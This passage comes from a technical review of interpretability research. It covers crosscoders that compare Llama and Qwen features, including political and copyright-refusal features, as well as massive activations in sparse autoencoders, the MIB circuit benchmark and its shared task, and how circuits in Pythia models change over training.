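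3. They pair the activations at the last token of each stretch, here "1989" in one model and "9" in the other, because the last token can draw on everything before it.

The procedure worked for 99.2 per cent of 1,000 sample texts with Llama and Qwen and 99.1 per cent with the other pair. Most failures were chat texts with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. The procedure also skips special tokens. If template tokens are as important in these models as in Gemma, the crosscoder may miss many features that distinguish one chat model from another.

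The training data for each comparison was 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 200 active at a time. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, so none of the differences was clear-cut.

They therefore built a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance. In the main version, 5 per cent of the features belong to A (the set $I_A$), 5 per cent to B ($I_B$), and the other 90 per cent to both ($I_S$):

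$$\hat{h}_A = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} z_j\, d_j^A + b_A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} z_j\, d_j^B + b_B.$$

A's exclusive features cannot take B's activations as input or help reconstruct them, so B's reconstruction error does not affect what these features come to represent. The change did not worsen reconstruction, with both designs explaining 82 per cent of the variance.

However, the design now fixes the relative norm of an exclusive feature at exactly 1 or 0, so the norm is no longer evidence that only one model has the feature. The design gives Llama and Qwen about 6,550 exclusive features each, and it would give two copies of Llama just as many. Evidence that these features are correctly labelled as exclusive has to come from outside the crosscoder.

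### Artificial concepts and transferred steering vectors

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial concepts, so they knew which concepts each model had. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 51 exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. To imitate a second architecture, they passed model B's directions through a random linear map and added an offset. They counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

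The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, as is probably the case for real models. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, as expected from the joint loss, but the dedicated design shortened the delay. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts in the exclusive sets. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

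The artificial models are convenient to compare because every concept is either wholly shared or exclusive to one model, and one linear map relates all the shared concepts. The test shows that the design can find such differences, but not that Llama and Qwen differ in this way.

The next test used the real models and concerned the shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three steering vectors computed in Llama without a crosscoder, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. For each vector $v^A$, they found the ten shared features closest to it in direction and averaged those features' directions in Qwen:

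$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

Once rescaled to the length of $v^A$, $v^B$ made Qwen behave much as $v^A$ made Llama behave. The sycophantic vector produced flattery in both models, and the hallucinating vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. No single feature could explain this, because the closest feature to each vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 to 0.38 with it.

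These responses were selected, and the results lack a baseline such as the average of ten random shared features. A baseline is most needed for hallucination, where the closest features were for formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists. Even if the transfer is genuine, it supports the claim that the shared features are aligned but provides little evidence about whether the features labelled exclusive are found in only one model.

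### The exclusivity score

The main independent check is an exclusivity score. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map with an offset to predict one model's activations from the other's, a method known as model stitching. They used the map to translate a feature's direction from, for example, Llama to Qwen. Then they steered Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the translated one, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and eleven strengths from 0 to 10. The language model Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over.

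They sampled 500 features of each type and kept those that were active, interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Scores for the dedicated design's exclusive features clustered at 5. The ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided features split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with many scoring 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs. This is evidence for the dedicated design, because the stitching map didn't depend on the crosscoder's split and could have transferred the features between models.

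The evidence that a given feature is missing from the other model is much weaker. A random sample of features that scored 5 includes Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years, marriage customs and the Django web framework. In one published example, steering Llama with a feature makes it talk about floating islands, but steering Qwen with the translated direction makes it repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen almost certainly has some representation of islands, so it is more likely that the map failed to find it.

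The translation itself may contribute to such failures. If the map from A to B is $h_B \approx Wh_A + b$, then adding $\alpha d$ to A's activation should change B's by

$$\big(W(h_A + \alpha d) + b\big) - \big(Wh_A + b\big) = \alpha W d.$$

The offset $b$ cancels, so the translated direction should be $Wd$. Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula gives $Wd + b$, which would add the same vector to every translated feature. If they implemented the formula as written, the extra $b$ would make features harder to transfer and raise exclusivity scores. The size of this effect depends on the size of $b$, and they could measure it by recomputing the scores without $b$.

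Relying on a language model, Claude, as the judge adds uncertainty. The judge gave the highest similarity rating for a Llama feature about legal deadlines and problems, although Qwen's steered responses were mostly broken sentences that repeated the word "problem". Under the rubric, the judge had to ignore incoherence, which makes it easy to credit a match on a single word. Claude also described the features, tested the descriptions and decided which features steered clearly enough to include, so its errors in these steps may not be independent. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 ratings by hand.

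### Political and copyright features

Several exclusive features corresponded to differences in behaviour. Unsteered Qwen refuses to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests. Raising the feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken call CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment makes Qwen produce propaganda, and lowering it gives a more truthful answer. Other Qwen features correspond to support for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Raising a Llama feature for American exceptionalism turns a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority.

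To measure the two main effects, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each feature on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the responses for ideology and coherence. The ideology ratings changed with steering strength, while the text stayed coherent. Steering the other model had almost no effect. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered responses still turned to China's ruling party or to the United States, so the features represent something more specific than propaganda or national pride in general.

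In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature makes the model call itself ChatGPT and another controls refusals on copyright grounds. Raising the copyright feature makes the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Lowering it removes the refusals, but the model then mostly invents text instead of reciting the original. Earlier work on censorship had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they hadn't known about this refusal behaviour, so the copyright feature is their best evidence that the method can discover something new.

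The paper also reports a CCP feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and treats it as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen's 8-billion-parameter base, so the two models may have inherited the feature from that base.

Retraining the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen changed the list of political features:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% exclusive | 3% exclusive | 5% exclusive (three seeds) |
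|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |

Even the most stable row groups features with rather different descriptions. One run's feature covers Chinese human rights issues and persecuted activists, while another's covers authoritarian and communist governments in general.

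These features are also a small selection. About 5,100 of Qwen's exclusive features and 4,100 of Llama's were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, mostly for general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many of these topics appeared in both models' exclusive sets, and both models refused requests about them in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that these features may be false positives, or that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They found no Llama-exclusive feature for Chinese government positions and no Qwen-exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

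They recommend using the method for screening and then verifying every candidate, and they claim only that a feature's representation is exclusive to one model. They say Llama knows about Chinese government positions but has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. A failed transfer through one map doesn't establish even this narrower claim. A more direct test would train a linear probe on Llama's activations to predict when Qwen's CCP feature fires. If the probe succeeded on new text, Llama would have a linear representation of much the same thing, and the difference would be in how the model uses it.

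### Massive activations

During training, Jiralerspong and Bricken left out any activation vector more than twice as long as the batch median. They call this particularly critical for Qwen, where some vectors were ten times the median length, especially at the first token. Such outliers come from massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These activations create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content.

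*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how massive activations affect learned features. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few outliers can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. At the middle layer, this direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, an earlier model than the one Jiralerspong and Bricken used. An SAE can then get a high reconstruction score while missing much of the variance in other directions. One SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed a third of the variance outside the first principal component.

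The first principal component also makes the most important features unstable. Take a direction $v$ and another direction $u$ at right angles to it, both of length one. An SAE can rebuild $2v$ with one feature, or with two whose other parts cancel:

$$2v = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A top-k SAE's training objective doesn't favour either solution as long as the SAE uses at most $k$ features, and any $u$ works, so each training run can learn a different set. Removing one feature of the pair upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so that feature comes near the top of any ranking by importance. An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its strength is 2, while the pair's strengths add up to 2.83.

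Delisle and Tan tested crosscoders as well, but they didn't pair two different models. All four pairs of activations came from Pythia-1.4B. They trained each crosscoder with three seeds and measured how many features recurred in another run, first as usual and then with the first principal component removed from both inputs during training and added back afterwards:

| Pair of inputs | Top 50 recurring, standard | Top 50 recurring, component removed | All features recurring, standard | All features recurring, component removed |
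|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 91.3% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| One copy with the component doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| Training step 71,000 and the final model | 2.7% | 93.0% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

Removing a random direction instead didn't help. Most features recurred at a similar rate with or without the component, so the problem is confined to the top of the ranking. But researchers look there first, and retraining a standard crosscoder would give them an almost entirely different top 50, even when the two inputs are identical.

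In the same experiments, however, massive activations didn't create false exclusive features. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as exclusive if its relative norm was above 0.9 or below 0.1, and they found none in the identical copies or in the pair with the doubled component.

The number of exclusive features depended on the penalty. With the L1 penalty that adds the two directions' lengths, up to 28 per cent of features were exclusive to layer 12 or layer 16 when the penalty was weakest, and about 1 per cent when it was strongest. A different penalty multiplies $z_j$ by the length of the two directions joined into one vector, giving $z_j\sqrt{\lVert d_j^A\rVert_2^2 + \lVert d_j^B\rVert_2^2}$. For directions of length one, this penalty is $1.41z_j$ for a shared feature and $2z_j$ for two exclusive ones. Crosscoders with this penalty found no exclusive features in any pair, and neither did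 top-k crosscoders. The percentage of exclusive features is therefore a poor measure of how much two sets of activations differ.

Minder and colleagues' results are probably less affected by massive activations, because the first principal component accounts for only 78 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, and important SAE features recurred reliably in that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's filter should remove much of the problem for Qwen. In Delisle and Tan's tests on published SAEs for Qwen models, dropping outliers almost closed the gap between the reported error and the error outside the first principal component. But a crosscoder trained on filtered activations learns nothing about the excluded tokens, and an SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on filtered GPT-2 activations reconstructed the outliers very poorly. Removing only the first principal component would keep those tokens in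 the comparison.

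## Ranking methods on several models with a shared benchmark

Most of the studies so far chose their own models, tasks and scores, so they can't show which of two methods is better, or whether the better one on GPT-2 is also better on Llama. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the models, the prompts and the corrupted version of each prompt, and has public leaderboards that score entries on hidden test prompts.

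MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Its tasks are indirect-object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into an easy part and a challenge part. MIB also includes a transformer with six layers of four heads, which the researchers trained to do the indirect-object task with a circuit specified in advance. They can check a method's answer directly only on this model, because the circuits in the other four are not known.

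### Scoring the connections

In the circuit track, a method gives an importance score to every edge, meaning a connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$. Exact activation patching measures how much patching the edge changes $m$, the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates that change with a gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{uv} = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\bigg|_{\mathrm{clean}}.$$

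Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $a_v$ is the input to $v$. The estimate fails when $m$ doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose $m = \min(a, 1)$ and corruption lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $Z$ points between the two prompts:

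$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}^{\mathrm{IG}}_{uv} = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{z}{Z}(e-e')},$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues use five points. If these fall at $a$ = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a gradient of 1, and the estimate is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. That is still too low, but the edge no longer looks useless. A slower variant interpolates the activations at each layer instead of the embeddings.

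### The area under the faithfulness curve

A method's scores define a whole series of circuits, depending on how many edges the experimenter keeps. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the proportion of edges kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

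Take two invented methods and three circuit sizes, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the edges. Method P has faithfulness 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and method Q has 0.2, 1.6 and 1.0. Joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\mathrm{CPR}_P = 0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.9+1.0}{2} + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{1.0+1.0}{2} = 0.88,$$

$$\mathrm{CPR}_Q = 0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.2+1.6}{2} + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{1.6+1.0}{2} = 1.01.$$

The same calculation on the distances from 1 gives a CMD of 0.02 for P and 0.43 for Q. Q scores higher on CPR even though its small circuit barely works, because its middle circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts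 its performance.

Half the area comes from circuits with more than half the edges. If a random ordering's faithfulness stays at zero until half the edges are included and then rises steadily to 1, the ordering gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. These scores are the null baselines, and Mueller and colleagues measured similar values for random circuits.

### Which rankings hold across models

The table gives CPR and then CMD for the indirect-object task, with averages over all eleven model-task combinations in MIB. The last column, for the model with the known circuit, gives the probability that a method scores an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so chance is 0.5.

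| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Average of 11 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.74 | 0.27 / 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 1.29 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.01 | 0.93 / 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (embeddings) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 3.20 / 0.04 | 2.08 / 0.01 | 1.56 / 0.07 | 0.71 |
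| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 2.07 / 0.03 | 1.60 / 0.01 | 1.30 / 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Neuron-level IG | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.52 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.09 / 0.83 | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.71 |

The most consistent result is that EAP-IG with embeddings beats plain EAP on CPR in all eleven combinations, and in nine of eleven on the hidden prompts. On CMD, it wins in four combinations, ties in four and loses in three, so its advantage is mainly in finding components that help.

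Exact patching is the best method on GPT-2 but does badly on Qwen, and on the known circuit it tends to score the real edges below the others. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests one edge at a time, which can mislead when components compensate for each other. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, for example, backup heads take over when the name-mover heads are patched. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the name movers lowered $m$ by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they also held downstream components at their clean values to prevent compensation, patching the name movers lowered $m$ by 1.16 and patching the backups lowered it by 0.60. But exact patching did best on GPT-2 despite these backups, so backups can't by themselves explain why it does badly on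 Qwen.

Rankings also change between tasks on the same model. Neuron-level integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any baseline for Llama on the colour questions, at 1.87, but gets 0.26 on ARC, no better than random. Its CMD on the colour questions is a poor 0.33, so the high CPR probably comes from overshooting. Scores can also depend on the test prompts. For Llama on ARC's challenge part, EAP-IG with embeddings has a CPR of 0.98 on the public prompts and 0.31 on the hidden ones.

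Scoring the methods against the known circuit changes the ranking again. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model, ties with EAP-IG (embeddings) at 0.71, though its circuits are far less faithful in every real model. One small artificial network is too little evidence to decide which ranking to trust, but it shows that faithfulness and recovery of the true edges can rank methods differently.

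### Finding a variable and swapping it

The causal-variable track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter there. An entrant proposes which part of the activations stores the position, and the benchmark tests the proposal by swapping that part between two prompts.

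Suppose the right answer to the original prompt is the fourth option, labelled D, and the right answer to the other prompt is the third option, labelled F. If the entrant has isolated the position, swapping the other prompt's position into the original prompt should make the model answer C, the third option's label in the original prompt. If the entrant has isolated the letter instead, the swap should make the model answer F. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

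Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace, a set of directions that need not line up with individual dimensions. With these directions as the columns of $Q$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the swap is

$$\tilde{h} = h + QQ^\top(h' - h),$$

where $h$ comes from the original prompt and $h'$ from the other one. DAS trains $Q$ to make the predicted answers come out. The alternatives learn a mask that selects ordinary dimensions or SAE features to swap, or simply swap the whole vector. Besides arithmetic and multiple choice, the track has prompts about cities, where the variables include a city's country. The table gives the average score over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

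| Method | Position, Gemma | Position, Llama | Position, Qwen | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Country, Gemma | Country, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 57 (67) | 58 (64) |
| Ordinary dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 53 (65) | 53 (59) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 49 (56) | 50 (57) |
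| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 49 (57) | 47 (53) |

This ranking is more stable across models than the one for circuits. DAS has the highest average everywhere except for the addition carry in Gemma, where every method is at chance. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores.

Averaged over layers, SAE features scored lower than ordinary dimensions in all 16 comparisons on Gemma and Llama. At the best layer, they scored higher in only three, all on Gemma and by one point each. This agrees with the weak results for SAEs against random baselines, but the swap also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. It leaves the SAE's reconstruction error as it was in the original prompt, so a variable that lies partly in that error can't be fully swapped. At its best layer, Gemma's SAE scores 65 for the position, while swapping the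 whole vector scores 77. Selecting every SAE feature would match the whole-vector swap except for the error, so the gap means that either the error matters or the mask's training missed useful features.

A high score also depends on the choice of prompts. DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when the two prompts differed only in whether they needed a carry, but it failed in those layers when the prompts were random pairs of sums. Mueller and colleagues think DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the matched pairs.

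### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited teams to improve on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams, eight of them for circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen for the indirect-object task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, changed how they chose edges after scoring them. They resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, reserved a share of the circuit for edges that help, and used integer programming to choose the set.

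The gains are somewhat smaller than they look, because Arad and colleagues scored the entries on the hidden prompts but their baseline figures match those that Mueller and colleagues give for the public prompts. Against the hidden-prompt baseline, EAP-IG (embeddings), the entry from Nikankin and colleagues ties on GPT-2 at 1.89, falls just behind on Qwen (1.71 against 1.73) and keeps a clear lead on Llama (2.39 against 2.04). The averaged scores also stay ahead of this baseline on GPT-2 and Qwen. Another entry, which scored whole paths from input to output, did very well on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24, but got only 0.35 on Qwen.

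Only one team entered the causal-variable track. It added nonlinear functions to DAS, which raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear map may compute a variable that the model itself doesn't have. Running the method on a model with random weights would be a useful check.

### Larger scores in 2026

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then reports an average of 5.6 on the CPR leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size, corrupts most of what lies outside the circuit, and adjusts the scores so that the model still favors the right answer. One training run therefore gives an ordering that works for all sizes.

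A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for rewarding this and for giving most of the weight to large circuits. They propose compactness, which measures how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight.

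Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the circuits that Arora and colleagues released with those from their own method, which scores sets of components together. Averaged over twelve combinations (counting addition and subtraction separately), CMD was about 0.92 for the released circuits, which is worse than MIB's random baseline, and 0.24 for their own. However, Arora and colleagues had trained their method to maximise the circuit's preference for the right answer, not to match the model's preference. Arora and colleagues' method scored better on a summary of faithfulness that ignores overshooting and favours small circuits.

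Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much patching a circuit damaged its intended task, then subtracted the average damage to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, patching the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest damaged the intended task about as much as patching those from the best methods on four of five tasks. But EAP-IG's score after subtraction was negative on three of the five, because the same heads ranked highly for different tasks. Holding downstream components fixed during training made circuits more specific on Qwen3 but worse on every measure on GPT-2 and Llama.

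### Missing combinations and missing architectures

MIB's circuit track covers eleven of the twenty possible combinations of its four models and five tasks, counting the two parts of ARC separately. GPT-2 can do only the indirect-object task, and Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so their sums don't have one-token answers. Mueller and colleagues also left out combinations where the model wasn't accurate enough. As a result, only the indirect-object task has results for all four models, and only Llama has results for all five tasks. A difference between Llama's average and GPT-2's would therefore mostly reflect the different tasks they were tested on.

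Slow methods have even fewer results. Exact patching has results for three of the eleven combinations, and some later papers test only one model, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses MIB only with Llama-3.1. Ranking methods by their averages over different combinations is unfair, so a comparison of two methods should use only the combinations for which both have results.

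All the models in MIB are transformers, so it can't show whether EAP-IG would also beat EAP on Mamba. Faithfulness can be measured from the model's outputs alone, but "1 per cent of the edges" has no obvious equivalent when the components are whole recurrent layers instead of attention heads. The causal-variable track would be easier to extend because Mamba has a residual stream. Entrants would have to search more token positions, though, because Mamba stores some information one token late.

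Circuits in two transformers can be similarly faithful without being equally well understood. EAP-IG's circuits for the indirect-object task have a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Llama. Researchers have also worked out what the name movers and other heads do in GPT-2, whereas the Llama result is only a ranked list of edges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as MIB test where a circuit is, not whether anyone can explain it. The Llama circuit would also be harder to explain because the model is larger. Llama has 1,024 attention heads to GPT-2's 144, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so 1 per cent of Llama's edges is about fifty times as many as 1 per cent of GPT-2's.

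## Following circuits across training, size and model family

MIB examines each model once, at the end of training. Companies often train or fine-tune their models further, so a circuit researchers find today may be out of date after the next update. To test how much circuits change, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues repeated one analysis throughout the training of Pythia models (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints in those with up to 2.8 billion.

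### Four tasks and an 80 per cent threshold

They chose tasks that small models can learn and that researchers had already studied in other models:

| Task | Prompt | Preferred continuation | Corrupted prompt | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | John gives Mary a drink | "Mary", not "John" | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | A woman's name | 70 |
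| Greater-than | A war lasted from 1732 to 17… | 33 or higher | The first year ends in 01 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 |

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on the first two tasks by the logit difference, which is the difference between the model's scores for the two words. The other two tasks have several right answers, so they subtracted the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.

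They ranked edges by integrated-gradients attribution patching, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, with a limit of 5 per cent of the edges.

All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning and sometimes slowed it down. On the indirect-object task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned only about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

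### Scoring heads for a function

To see which components accompany these abilities, Tigges and colleagues scored attention heads for four functions: induction, name moving, succession and copy suppression. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in an ordered list, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat.

Each function has its own test. For name movers, it is the copy score, which asks what a head would write if it attended entirely to a name:

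$$\mathrm{copy}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[n \in \mathrm{top5}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_n W_{OV}^h)\,W_U\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_n$ is the residual stream at name $n$ after the first MLP layer, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to the vectors it attends to. LN and $W_U$ are the model's final layer norm and unembedding matrix, used as in the logit lens. The copy score is the share of the $N$ names for which the name itself is among the five highest-scoring tokens. The induction score measures attention on repeated sequences. The successor score is the share of pairs, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, for which the head scores the correct successor above every other item in the test set.

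For each checkpoint $t$ and function $f$, they added up the scores of the heads in that checkpoint's circuit $C_t$,

$$E_f(t) = \sum_{h\in C_t} s_f(h,t),$$

and rescaled the totals to compare them over time. Most models' induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at around the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in indirect-object performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but at more varied speeds and strengths.

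Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the new abilities, and that the limit on how fast the heads form may explain why larger models don't learn faster. They suggest that the timing is shared because all Pythia models train on the same data, so each pattern appears equally often in every model's training, and common patterns may be learnable at about the same point whatever the model's size.

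### Circuits found before the model can do the task

The search returns a circuit at every checkpoint, including those where the model can't do the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that these early circuits are generally not meaningful. Suppose an early model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a logit difference of only 0.02. A circuit then passes the 80 per cent threshold if it produces a difference of 0.016, which a handful of arbitrary edges could do by chance. The edge scores are also unreliable, because they estimate each edge's effect on a very small preference.

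This affects claims about emergence because $E_f(t)$ counts only heads in the circuit. After 1 billion tokens, a head might already copy names well, but it adds nothing to the total until the search includes it, which the search can't do reliably until the model can do the task. Name movers and task performance would therefore tend to rise together in these curves even if the heads had formed earlier. Scoring every head in the model would avoid the problem. The result for induction heads is better supported because earlier work that scored heads directly had put their onset at 2 to 5 billion tokens.

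In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran into the same difficulty with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published training checkpoints. They identified a separate circuit for each prompt and measured what share of its components appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. This reuse was highest in the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined. But the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so they found the effects of ablating the circuits hard to interpret. When accuracy is near chance, high reuse may only mean that the same general-purpose components affect the model's output on every prompt.

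### Heads change while the algorithm persists

Individual heads still gained and lost functions after the circuits had formed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 was gaining it. The model's performance didn't fall. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which other components compensate for a lost one, may contribute to this stability, but they didn't test it.

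A list of heads therefore can't show whether the model still solves the task in the same way. To test the algorithm separately, Tigges and colleagues worked out Pythia-160M's indirect-object circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps, working backwards from the answer:

1. Name movers and copy-suppression heads change the scores of the names directly.
2. S-inhibition heads tell the name movers where to attend.
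3. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of a word, supply the S-inhibition heads with information about the repeated name.

At each checkpoint, they looked for heads of the expected types again, wherever these now were, and used path patching to measure how much of each step these heads accounted for:

$$r_k = \frac{\text{effect of heads of the expected types on step } k}{\text{effect of all heads that could influence step } k}.$$

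The second ratio could stay the same if S-inhibition moved from one head to another, but it would fall if the model began directing its name movers in some other way. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the first step. None shifted dramatically when heads changed functions.

This is good evidence that replacing a head doesn't necessarily change the algorithm, but the test misses some changes. The first ratio combines name movers with copy-suppression heads, so a model could switch from promoting "Mary" to suppressing "John" without changing the ratio. The third step is also easier to pass than the second. An S-inhibition head had to meet three conditions when the researchers ablated its positional signal, whereas a head counted towards the third step if its induction or duplicate-token score was above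 average and manual inspection confirmed its role. A baseline with randomly chosen heads would show how high the ratios could be by chance.

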